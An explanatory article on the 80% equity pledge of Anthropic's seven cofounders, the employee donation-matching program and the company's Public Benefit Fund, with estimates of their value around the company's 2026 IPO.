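# The charitable pledges of Anthropic's cofounders and staff: what was promised and what it may be worth

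## What have Anthropic's cofounders promised, and does it bind them?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of AI models. Seven people founded it in January 2021 after leaving a rival, OpenAI, because they wanted a company that gave safety a clearer priority, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). All seven have since promised to give 80% of their stakes in Anthropic to philanthropy. For some years, few people outside the company knew of the promise. It drew wide attention in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The share price put the value of the promised stakes at $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

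The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown, the chief compute officer; Jack Clark, who heads the company's Anthropic Institute; Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer; Sam McCandlish, the chief architect; and Chris Olah, who leads research into what happens inside AI models. Each owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Benjamin Mann has also worked at Anthropic since its founding, and people often call him a cofounder. Anthropic does not count him as one in its stock market filing, so the filing's account of the pledge does not cover him.

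The founders promised to give equity, which is ownership of part of a company, held as shares or as rights to receive shares later. Before an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, a US company must file a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The S-1 describes the business, its owners and its risks for potential investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft confidentially, and the S-1 became public on October 26. The company priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began the next day.

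### How the pledge became public

The first public sign that all the founders had made a pledge was a passing remark in *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among the cofounders that Anthropic released in December 2024. One of them mentions having done "the 80% pledge thing" and recalls that everybody's reaction was "Yes, obviously we're gonna do this."

*Anthropic leadership conversation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduced the line, and a reader asked what the 80% was a share of and what conditions applied. The reply, sourced only to "an Anthropic human", was that all of the founders had committed 80% of their equity, that it was "set aside in some way", and that they had not donated anything yet. A web search at the time found only one earlier mention, by Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, that she had pledged 80% of her equity. Other forum users then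 repeated the claim second-hand, and at least one added that the pledge was apparently not legally binding. Although this evidence was thin, the main claim held up.

About a year later, Amodei confirmed the pledge under his own name. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, he wrote that all of the cofounders "have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth". He shared the essay on January 26, 2026, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*.

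The reason he gives there is that AI may create "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Fortune (2026) reported his comparison of Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion with John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, which it already exceeds, though most of AI's economic effect is still to come. Amodei concludes that the wealthy have an obligation to help. He regrets that many rich people in technology now dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, and replies that the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV/AIDS program abroad, have saved tens of millions of lives. The blog post *soup of numbers and operations* reproduces a passage in which he goes further, writing that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

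It is less clear that this argument originally moved the seven to pledge, since the pledge is at least a year older than the essay. Some of them were interested in charity long before they had money. According to Pollard, Kaplan recalled in 2025 that he and Dario Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car ride to an event discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Several founders also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where evidence suggests they do the most good. Someone with those views might well pledge most of a fortune without any theory about AI and inequality.

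Anthropic included the promise in its S-1 nine months after the essay, stating that each cofounder had pledged "to dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

### Wealth or equity

Amodei's "our wealth" and the S-1's "personal equity in Anthropic" cover different things. Wealth is everything a founder owns, less debts, including cash, houses and other investments, while the S-1 wording covers only Anthropic shares. For a founder whose fortune is almost entirely Anthropic stock, the two amounts are nearly equal at first but diverge as the founder sells shares. The seven sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that is about $1.9 billion before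 fees and taxes. That cash is part of their wealth, but whether the equity pledge still covers it depends on when the shares are counted, and the founders have not named a date.

So far the gap is small, because 23 million shares are only about 1.4% of what the seven held together. It could become large. Suppose a founder starts with 240 million shares, sells 100 million over the coming years and keeps the money:

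- If the pledge covers the equity held at the IPO, it comes to 192 million shares. That is more than the 140 million the founder has left, so he or she would have to make up the difference in cash.
- If it covers only the equity still in hand when the giving starts, it comes to 112 million shares.
- If it covers wealth, it comes to the same 112 million shares plus 80% of the cash that remains after tax and spending, and 80% of everything else the founder owns.

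The meaning of "personal" is also unclear. The ownership table in the S-1 counts shares that a founder holds directly or through trusts. It also counts 2,185,400 options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and 639,500 restricted stock units (shares promised on a schedule) for each founder, and for Daniela Amodei about 264,500 more that belong to her husband. Anthropic has not said which of these the pledge includes. The options and stock units make little difference because they are just over 1% of each stake. Shares in trusts might matter more, since the size of those holdings and the terms of the trusts would determine how much a founder is free to give.

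The verbs also differ. Donating shares means giving them up, but a founder could arguably "dedicate" shares to philanthropic causes by earmarking them while still owning them. The S-1 wording is firmer in one respect, because the founders "each" pledge 80%, so no founder can rely on another's giving to meet the pledge.

Some retellings of the pledge say the founders will give "at least 80%", which suggests they might give more. Amodei and the company promised 80%, without the words "at least", and a founder who gives exactly that much has fulfilled the pledge.

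### What the law requires

Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that the pledges are not legally binding and are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The company says their timing, amounts and recipients are all undecided, so it does not guarantee the pledged 80%.

A founder could therefore give less, give decades from now, or change their mind. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, usually where a particular charity has relied on it, but the founders have not named any charity that could make that case. The remaining constraint is reputation, since backing out quietly would be embarrassing after the chief executive made the promise in a widely read essay and the company repeated it to the regulator and to investors. It is uncertain how much this would influence the founders, because billionaires with public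 pledges have often been slow to pay.

The position changes once shares leave a founder's hands. Sataua lists the routes open to them:

- **Charities.** A founder can give shares straight to an organization that does the work, which can then sell them and spend the money.
- **Private foundations.** These are charities that usually have a single donor or family behind them. A founder could sit on the board and help choose the grants.
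- **Donor-advised funds.** These are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor gives up ownership of the shares at once and recommends grants from the account later, with no annual payout requirement.

Founders could also use other philanthropic vehicles. Donors can't take back a completed gift made by any of the three routes, but a founder who gives through a foundation or a donor-advised fund keeps a strong influence over where the money ends up and, with a donor-advised fund, when. This matters for Amodei's own argument, because giving through a foundation or fund shrinks a personal fortune but does less to spread the influence that comes with it.

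At least one founder, Dario Amodei, has begun giving shares away. The S-1 lists about 245 million shares under his name, but Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of them, just under 2%, are in donor-advised funds, which means he no longer owns them and cannot take them back. He has not said whether they count toward the 80% pledge. They are also the only visible support for the old forum report that the founders' equity was "set aside in some way". The other six may have given up shares irrevocably, but the published accounts of the ownership table do not show it.

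Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that the seven signed a nonbinding pledge, but the founders have not published a signed text. They have announced no deadline or schedule and have not committed to reporting progress. Outsiders will still be able to track some of the giving, because US securities law requires directors and senior executives of a listed company, which would include both Amodeis, to disclose gifts of its shares within two business days. These disclosures would show shares going into a foundation or fund, but not what happened to them afterwards.

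### Giving away shares and keeping the votes

Shares usually carry votes, so a founder who gives away most of a company also gives up most of the voting power. This is a common reason founders delay large gifts, and Anthropic's cofounders have largely removed it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by the Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose only initial members are the seven cofounders. The share gives no claim on profits or on the value of the business, but it carries 50.1% of the total vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Investors in the IPO bought Class A shares with one vote each, and all the Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of that vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports the company's warning that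 these investors will generally be unable to change the result of a stockholder vote, however they vote.

A cofounder stays in the LLC by keeping at least 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the IPO. For a cofounder who held 240 million, the minimum is 4.8 million. Fulfilling the pledge would leave 48 million, ten times the minimum, and the cofounder could give away as much as 98% and still help decide how to vote the Class F share. A cofounder can also keep the votes on donated shares. Dario Amodei uses proxy agreements to vote the 4.6 million shares in his donor-advised funds.

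This arrangement makes the pledge easier to keep, since no founder has to choose between honoring it and holding on to the company. But the pledge covers only wealth, so it falls short of the standard in Amodei's essay, which asked the leaders of the AI boom to give up power as well.

The founders' control still has limits. If most of them cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, also elects a majority of the board through its own special share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nonetheless expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely. By his reading, they can overrule the trust if the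 employees side with them, and the trust takes charge only when enough founders have left.

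## How much is the cofounders' pledge worth?

At the closing share price on December 3, 2026, the cofounders' pledge was worth about $163 billion, provided they carry it out in full, which no law obliges them to do. At the IPO price two weeks earlier it was worth $112 billion. The promise was the same on both dates, and the difference comes entirely from the share price:

Value of the pledge = shares held × 80% × share price

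Lichtenberg compiled the S-1's figures for each founder's holdings as of September 30. The last column shows the result of the formula at the IPO price of $83.

| Cofounder | Shares (millions) | 80% at $83 a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | 244.2 | $16.2 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242.9 | $16.1 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 | $16.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242.3 | $16.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 | $16.0 billion |
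| Dario Amodei | 240.6 | $16.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 | $15.4 billion |
| Together | 1,685.5 | $111.9 billion |

Together the seven cofounders held about 1.69 billion shares, worth $140 billion at $83 a share. They have promised 80% of those shares, or about 1.35 billion, so every $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35 billion.

These share counts are a slightly inaccurate measure of what the founders can give. They may be too high because they include 15.3 million options, but even if those were worthless, the pledge at $83 a share would fall by only $1.0 billion. They may also be too low because the table leaves out any options and stock units that vest (become the founder's own) more than 60 days after its date.

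The counts also predate the founders' sales in the IPO. Anthropic (2026) put the total for all selling stockholders at 23,648,646 shares, so the seven founders together sold at most that many. If the pledge doesn't cover the cash from these sales, its value at the IPO price drops by at most $1.6 billion, to about $110 billion.

### Estimates since January 2026

Published estimates of the pledge rose more than fivefold in ten months. The earliest were made without share counts. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported Forbes's estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion. At that estimate, 80% of the seven founders' combined wealth is about $21 billion. Forbes had not yet accounted for funding talks that valued Anthropic at $350 billion, up from $183 billion.

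Anthropic closed a funding round at a $380 billion valuation in mid-February. Soon afterwards, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* used that valuation and a newer Forbes estimate that each founder owned roughly 1.8% of the company to value the cofounders' pledge at $37.8 billion.

Once the S-1 was public, Sataua could multiply actual share counts by the price in the last private round, and Pollard later gave the value at the IPO price. The December 3 close of $121.04 comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026), an automated news summary. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's market report from the next morning, puts the shares at $114.44, down 5.45%, which implies the same close.

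| Date (2026) | Source | Price or valuation | Founders' combined stake | Value of the pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 27 | Forbes's estimates, in Fore | $3.7 billion per founder | About 14%, if Forbes used the $183 billion valuation | About $21 billion |
| Early 2026 | Transformer | $380 billion for the company | About 12.4% | $37.8 billion |
| October 26 | Sataua | $58.90 a share, last private round | 1.69 billion shares, about 10% | $79.4 billion |
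| November 23 | Pollard | $83 a share, IPO price | 1.69 billion shares, about 9% | $112 billion |
| December 3 | Calculated from the close in AiSeek | $121.04 a share | 1.69 billion shares, about 9% | $163 billion |

The shares seem to have closed even higher on December 4. *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (商业侦探社, 2026), an AI-generated article, reported a record close, up 4.1% on the day, but gave no closing price. A rise of that size implies about $126 a share and a pledge worth about $170 billion.

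The October figure also comes with a caveat. Investors in the last private round, Series H, paid $589.01 a share, equivalent to $58.90 after Anthropic split its common stock ten for one in September. But they bought preferred stock, which, as Lichtenberg points out, has rights that common stock lacks, so the founders' shares may have been worth somewhat less at the time.

### A more valuable company, smaller stakes

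The estimates rose because Anthropic became much more valuable. Better information about the founders' stakes actually pulled them down.

Before the S-1, outsiders guessed that each founder owned between 1% and 3% of the company. At a valuation of $380 billion, that range puts the pledge between $21 billion and $64 billion. The S-1 does not state the total number of shares, but Lichtenberg worked it out from another disclosure. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund, a company-owned fund separate from the founders' pledge, and said they were 5% of its fully diluted shares on June 30, meaning all the shares that would exist if every option and other right to receive shares were used. The total must have been about 16.9 billion, so each founder had about 1.4% and the seven together about 10%.

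That is well below the stake implied by the $37.8 billion estimate. If $37.8 billion is 80% of the founders' holdings, the holdings were worth $47.25 billion, or 12.4% of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation. (Seven stakes of 1.8% make 12.6%, but Transformer rounded down in its calculation.) Between that estimate and the IPO, Anthropic's valuation almost quadrupled, to about $1.5 trillion, while the estimated value of the pledge only tripled. If the founders had held 12.4% at the IPO, their pledge would have been worth $149 billion.

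Dilution could explain some of the gap. When a company issues new shares, existing holders own a smaller percentage of it. For dilution to shrink 12.4% to 10%, Anthropic would have had to issue about 3.4 billion shares between February and the end of June. In May it raised $65 billion in Series H at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money (Anthropic, 2026). The new investors therefore received 6.7% of the company, which would have reduced a 12.4% stake to 11.6% and explains only about a third of the gap.

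To close the rest of the gap, Anthropic would have needed to add another 2.3 billion shares, twice as many as in Series H. New stock for employees would account for some. Amazon's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, might account for more, since the June total treats them as fully converted. The founders may also have sold shares in late February, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth, but there is no public sign that they did. It seems more likely that the 1.8% figure was too high.

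Dividing the founders' holdings by too few shares overstates their percentage. On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share. That implies about 13.2 billion shares, far fewer than the fully diluted total, and the founders hold 12.7% of them. Multiplying such a percentage by a fully diluted valuation overstates the value of their stake. It is unclear whether Forbes did this, but the two kinds of total are easy to mix up. Canelakes valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, fully diluted, at $83 a share. Two weeks later a Chinese market report, 中国证券报's *道指七连涨、美股科技股承压，Anthropic股价创收盘新高* (2026), also gave $1.5 trillion, but at $111.78 a share, which implies a smaller share count.

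The IPO diluted the founders again. Anthropic sold 1.10 billion new shares to the public and 313 million in a private placement at the same price, leaving each founder with about 1.3% of the fully diluted total. This had little effect on the value of the pledge, because the founders kept all but the few shares they sold, and Anthropic received $83 in cash, before fees, for each new share. Such dilution is mainly a problem for estimates that start from a percentage of the company, which is a good reason to use share counts now that they are public.

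### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic had marketed the IPO at $70 to $78 a share, which would have made the pledge worth between $94 billion and $105 billion. It priced the shares at $83 instead, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19. At that moment the pledge was worth $150 billion. The gain soon faded, as the closing prices in Canelakes show:

- November 19: $97.17, for a pledge of $131 billion
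- November 20: $88.91, or $120 billion
- November 23: $87.64, or $118 billion

Later that week the shares fell as low as $73.85, below the IPO price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The pledge was then worth just under $100 billion. The stock recovered to close at $106.45 on November 30 and $121.04 on December 3. In less than two weeks, the price had risen 64% from its low and the pledge had gained about $64 billion.

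At $121.04 a share, Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion on a fully diluted basis, more than Wall Street's October estimates of roughly $2 trillion. But the price is still very volatile. On the morning of December 4, the shares fell from a high of $124.17 to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market opening, which reduced the value of the pledge by $13 billion.

Because the pledge's value swings this much, a dollar figure for it is of little use without a date. The pledge was worth more than $100 billion at every daily close reported so far, but not at the late November low.

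### Selling 1.35 billion shares

Even on a given day, the market price probably overstates how much cash the pledged shares would bring in. The price reflects the latest trades, which involve a tiny part of the company. A charity that sold a few thousand shares would get roughly that price, but someone selling hundreds of millions would soon run out of buyers at that price and have to accept less. Other investors might also sell first if they saw such a large sale coming.

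The founders have pledged more shares than the 1.127 billion that investors bought in the IPO, the largest on record. On December 4, investors traded about $21.6 billion of Anthropic's shares, the third-highest total for any US stock that day, according to 商业侦探社. The pledged shares would equal about eight days of trading at that pace. If charities limited their sales to a tenth of each day's trading to avoid pushing the price down, they would need about 80 trading days, or nearly four months, and longer if trading were slower.

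Temporary conditions may also be inflating the current price. Most existing holders cannot sell yet because of lockups, so investors are mainly trading the IPO shares, which are about 6% of the fully diluted total. More shares will come onto the market as the lockups end. Anthropic's entry into the Nasdaq-100 stock index on December 21 (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026) is also raising demand, because funds that track the index will have to buy the stock. Those funds hold more than $800 billion, by AiSeek's count.

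The IPO gives a rough idea of how large the discount could be. Investors bought 1.44 billion shares at $83, including the private placement, which is slightly more shares than the founders have pledged. The stock closed its first day at $97.17, so the sellers got about 15% less than that closing price. The same discount would cut the December 3 value of the pledge from $163 billion to about $139 billion. The comparison is loose because nobody knew the market price when Anthropic set the $83 price, and the shares traded well below $83 the following week.

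Charities could reduce the discount by selling gradually, and the founders could help by spreading their gifts over several years. The cash raised would then depend on Anthropic's share price over that period, which could be far above or below the price in December 2026.

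## How much could employees and the company add?

Anthropic's employees have pledged roughly 240 million shares to charity, and the company has set aside more than 550 million of its own to match them. At the December 3 close of $121.04, these shares were worth about $97 billion in total. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth $102 billion that day, into its Public Benefit Fund, which it still owns. The company's numbers come from its S-1, but the employees' number is an outside estimate and could be far off.

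### How the equity donation program works

Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity. Its equity donation program lets employees pledge some of that equity to charities of their choice, and Anthropic adds shares of its own (the company match). About half of the staff take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff, Canelakes reported from plan documents filed with the S-1. In its job listings, Anthropic offered a three-to-one match on up to half of an employee's equity grant in 2022, and a one-to-one match on up to a quarter by early 2025. People who joined and pledged under the old terms appear to have kept them. It is less certain that someone who joined before 2025 but had not yet pledged can still get the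 three-to-one match.

Suppose two employees each have 100,000 shares and pledge as many as the company will match. At $87.64, the closing price on November 23, the results are:

| | Early hire | Later hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee pledges | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Charities get | 200,000 shares ($17.5 million) | 50,000 shares ($4.4 million) |
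| Employee keeps | 50,000 shares ($4.4 million) | 75,000 shares ($6.6 million) |

The early hire gives up twice as many shares as the later one, but charities receive four times as many in the early hire's case, or twice that hire's entire original stake. The newer terms cut the most Anthropic can owe on a grant of this size from 150,000 shares to 25,000.

Published descriptions of the program do not specify whether a pledge binds an employee before the shares reach a charity or a donor-advised fund, or what happens to the pledge if the employee leaves before the shares vest. This matters because employees have not yet transferred most of the pledged shares. Lockups prevent many of them from selling or giving away most of their stock until spring 2027.

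### What the $23 billion rests on

The commonly cited figures for the program come from TechCrunch, a technology news site. On November 19, with the shares at about $95, it estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion in stock and that Anthropic would add $53 billion.

Both figures depend on one disclosure in the S-1. Anthropic had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet pledges made before September 30, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. At $95 a share, 550 million shares are worth $52 billion, very close to TechCrunch's figure for the match. TechCrunch therefore seems to have treated the whole reserve as match and calculated employees' pledges from it.

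That last step relies on an assumed average match of 2.3 company shares for each employee share, which is the ratio of the $53 billion added to the $23 billion of pledges. That would be the average if about 65% of the pledged shares were matched three for one and the rest one for one.

A different mix would change the result considerably:

- If every pledged share gets three for one, employees have pledged about 183 million shares, worth $17 billion at $95. With the match, charities would get about $70 billion.
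- If every pledged share gets one for one, employees have pledged 550 million shares, worth $52 billion. Charities would get about $105 billion.

The true figure is probably nearer the low end. Early employees can pledge a larger fraction of their equity, and many hold more shares because they typically received their grants when Anthropic was worth far less. If they account for 90% of the pledged shares, the average match is 2.8 to one and employees have pledged about $19 billion. The total with the match would be about $71 billion, only $5 billion below TechCrunch's estimate, because the company contributes most of the money in both estimates.

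The reserve might include the employees' own shares, in which case the whole program would be worth only about $52 billion at $95 a share. This reading seems less likely, because a company usually reserves shares that it may have to issue, and employees' grants come out of separate stock plans. Pledges made after September 30 would raise the total.

The size of the reserve also suggests that the cofounders almost certainly get no match on their pledge, or at most a very small one. Matching half of their 1.69 billion shares three for one would take about 2.5 billion company shares, more than four times the reserve for everyone. Even the newer terms would take 421 million shares, leaving little for the staff.

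### How an early estimate fell short

In early 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation, one outside estimate put giving from its founders and employees at $90 million a year before the match:

$60 billion × 30% × 50% × 20% × 20% ÷ 4 years = $90 million a year

The estimate assumed that founders and employees owned 30% of the company, half of this had vested, and 20% of these people would donate 20% of their equity within four years. Including the match, donations would total $180 million a year at one for one or $360 million at three for one. Its author considered the estimate conservative, but at least one reader thought the assumptions about donors were very optimistic.

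Over four years, $90 million a year is $360 million. TechCrunch's figure of $23 billion is 64 times that, and it leaves out the founders. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic's higher value. At $95 a share, the company was worth about $1.7 trillion fully diluted, 29 times the $60 billion valuation.

The rest comes from donors pledging a larger share of the company. The early estimate was that donors would give 0.6% of the company over four years, but employees now seem to have pledged about 1.3% (counting the new shares from the IPO), or 2.2 times as much. Higher participation could explain the whole increase, since about half of the staff take part instead of the assumed 20%.

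The estimate's biggest error in percentage terms was treating the founders like any other employee. Their pledge covers more than five times as many shares as the staff have pledged.

The two figures also measure different things. The early estimate was a yearly rate of giving, whereas the $23 billion is the total pledged, with no common schedule. Even if employees honor every pledge, they could give much less than $23 billion in any particular year.

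### What the match costs other shareholders

Anthropic pays the match in shares, which it records as a non-cash expense. Before the IPO, the company told prospective investors that this expense came to more than $660 million for the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, according to Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

The $660 million is probably a small part of the eventual bill. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion over that period, which implies a price of $12 to $25 a share, based on about 15 billion shares after adjusting for the later split. At those prices, $660 million would cover very roughly 25 million to 55 million shares, or at most a tenth of the reserve.

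The rest could be far more expensive. US accounting rules generally require a company to record a conditional gift as an expense when the condition is met, at the gift's value at that time. If the match falls under this rule, and Anthropic owes it only when an employee donates, a higher share price would increase the expense recorded for each matched share. At the IPO price, 550 million shares were worth about $46 billion.

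The more direct cost to investors is dilution. Issuing 550 million new shares would shrink every other holder's stake by about 3%, so someone with $10,000 of stock would in effect contribute about $300. The share price may already reflect part of this, because the S-1 disclosed the reserve before the IPO.

Investors can reasonably object that they are paying for gifts to charities that employees choose, but they have little power to stop the program, since the founders can generally outvote them. A conventional company would have to justify a charitable program this large mainly by its benefits to the business.

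Anthropic has a stronger defense because it is a public benefit corporation. As it warns on the cover of its S-1, Delaware law requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The match is also a form of pay, and Anthropic advertised it in job listings. A three-for-one match could be worth more than a larger salary to someone who already plans to give away much of their income. It may have helped Anthropic hire such people when it was small and its shares might never have been worth much. This argument is weaker for recent hires, who join a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The less generous terms since 2025 are consistent with that.

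### The Public Benefit Fund

The largest item in TechCrunch's total is a contribution from Anthropic itself, not its employees. On October 18, the company announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The S-1, filed eight days later, shows that it had contributed the shares.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike shares in a donor-advised fund, the Anthropic shares it holds still belong to an Anthropic subsidiary. Charities gain nothing until the fund spends those shares or gives them away.

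Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this structure over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. Anthropic might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

The downside of this flexibility is that limited liability companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. Anthropic has promised more detail on who will govern the fund but has not announced a timetable for spending.

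Faisal reports that the fund holds Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the public's Class A stock but no voting rights. These shares generally convert to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer or recipient gets them, so the fund can give them to a charity, which can then sell them on the open market.

The fund could soon become much larger. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 IPO price, which would put the first threshold at about $124.50 a share. The stock may have passed it on December 4, when it seems to have closed at about $126.

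An extra 2% would be about 367 million shares, worth $46 billion at the threshold price. The fund would then hold about $151 billion in stock, compared with $70 billion at the IPO price, so a 50% rise in the share price would more than double its value. But the board can choose whether to add the shares, and Anthropic has not said how long the company must stay above a threshold. It is also unclear whether the next threshold would be $166, twice the baseline, or $186.75, 50% above the first threshold.

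### How the totals fit together

TechCrunch's widely quoted total of $156 billion combines the fund, the employees' pledges and the match. It excludes the cofounders' pledge, which was worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The two figures can't be added directly, because the first is based on about $95 a share and the second on $83. The table uses the same price for every part. Percentages are calculated from the 16.9 billion fully diluted shares on June 30, and some sums differ slightly because of rounding.

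| Part | Shares (millions) | Share of company | Value at $95 | Value at $121.04 (December 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 5.0% | $80 billion | $102 billion |
| Employees' pledges, estimated | 242 | 1.4% | $23 billion | $29 billion |
| Company match, estimated | 558 | 3.3% | $53 billion | $68 billion |
| TechCrunch's total | 1,647 | 9.7% | $156 billion | $199 billion |
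| Cofounders' pledge | 1,348 | 8.0% | $128 billion | $163 billion |
| Everything | 2,995 | 17.7% | $285 billion | $363 billion |

The broadest total therefore reached about $363 billion on December 3. More than a quarter of that is in a fund that Anthropic owns, and almost half depends on the founders keeping a promise that is not legally binding.

Canelakes and Faisal both compare TechCrunch's total of $156 billion with the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. The total would be about a quarter of that amount, but this compares a one-time pool of shares with a single year of donations. Spread evenly over ten years, the $156 billion would add about 2.5% to each year's American giving at the 2025 level.

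In May, Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, calculated that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, as Pollard reported. Her figure covers several companies and predates Anthropic's IPO, so it can't be added to the totals above.

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. EconoTimes confirms that this figure includes the fund and the founders' and employees' commitments, but the parts in the table add up to only 17.7%. The difference is about 390 million shares, worth $47 billion at the December 3 price.

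Loose rounding may be the whole explanation, since Anthropic said "roughly." Employees may also have pledged more than TechCrunch assumed. If all of them were on one-for-one terms, the total would be 19.5%, although that is hard to reconcile with the generous terms for early staff. Since Anthropic made the statement, it has issued 1.4 billion new shares in the IPO and the private placement, so the same commitments now cover about 16% of the company.

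## How much will reach charities, when, and for which causes?

Charities will probably receive little of the pledged stock before mid-2027. Most employees cannot give away most of their shares until spring, the cofounders may have to hold most of theirs until November 2027, and the money could then stay in donor-advised funds for years. Estimates of the eventual yearly giving differ about eightfold, depending on whether these donors give like foundations or like other billionaires. Their ties to effective altruism suggest that AI safety and global health will receive substantial funding, but few have announced where they will give.

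### From pledge to grant

An employee's pledged shares must first vest, which takes about four years of work for a full grant at most US startups. The lockup, a period after an IPO when insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares, must also end. The employee can then transfer the shares to a charity or a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic adds its match. The recipient sells the shares, and the cash goes to a working charity, either directly or as a grant from the fund.

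The lockups run from the IPO prospectus of November 18, 2026, on terms that Canelakes sets out:

| Holders | Lockup ends by | Possible early release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most holders, including employees | May 17, 2027 (180 days) | After first-quarter 2027 results |
| Cofounders | November 18, 2027 (365 days) | Some shares around mid-May, the rest after third-quarter 2027 results |

Companies usually report first-quarter results in late April or May and third-quarter results in late October or November, so the early releases may bring these dates forward by only a few weeks.

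The founders already have some money to give. Their IPO sales brought in about $1.9 billion before fees and taxes. Dario Amodei's donor-advised funds also hold 4.6 million shares, worth $557 million on December 3, though the lockup may cover those shares too.

Tax rules encourage donors to spread out very large gifts. An American who gives appreciated stock to a public charity or a donor-advised fund can generally deduct gifts worth no more than 30% of their income each year, and can carry the excess forward for only five years. A founder with a steady income of $1 billion a year who gave away $10 billion of stock at once could deduct at most $1.8 billion of it over six years.

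A donor-advised fund can also hold money long after the gift is complete. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but donor-advised funds have no minimum. Bridgespan (2024), a nonprofit consultancy, cites a median payout of 9% a year, while Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, uses an average of 20–25%. Both can be right, because a few large, active accounts can pull the average well above the median.

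Without investment returns, an account that pays out 9% a year still holds 39% of its money after ten years, and one that pays out 20% holds 11%. If the investments grow by 10% a year, the first account never shrinks.

### How billionaires have kept a similar promise

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Its signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. Like the cofounders' pledge, it is not legally binding.

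Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, tried to work out who had kept the promise. They wrote the report for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on large fortunes. For each signer, they estimated:

Share given = charitable gifts ÷ (remaining wealth + charitable gifts)

Of the 22 US signers who had died, 8 had given away at least half their wealth, counting bequests. The average across all 22 was 43%. Only Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune while he was alive.

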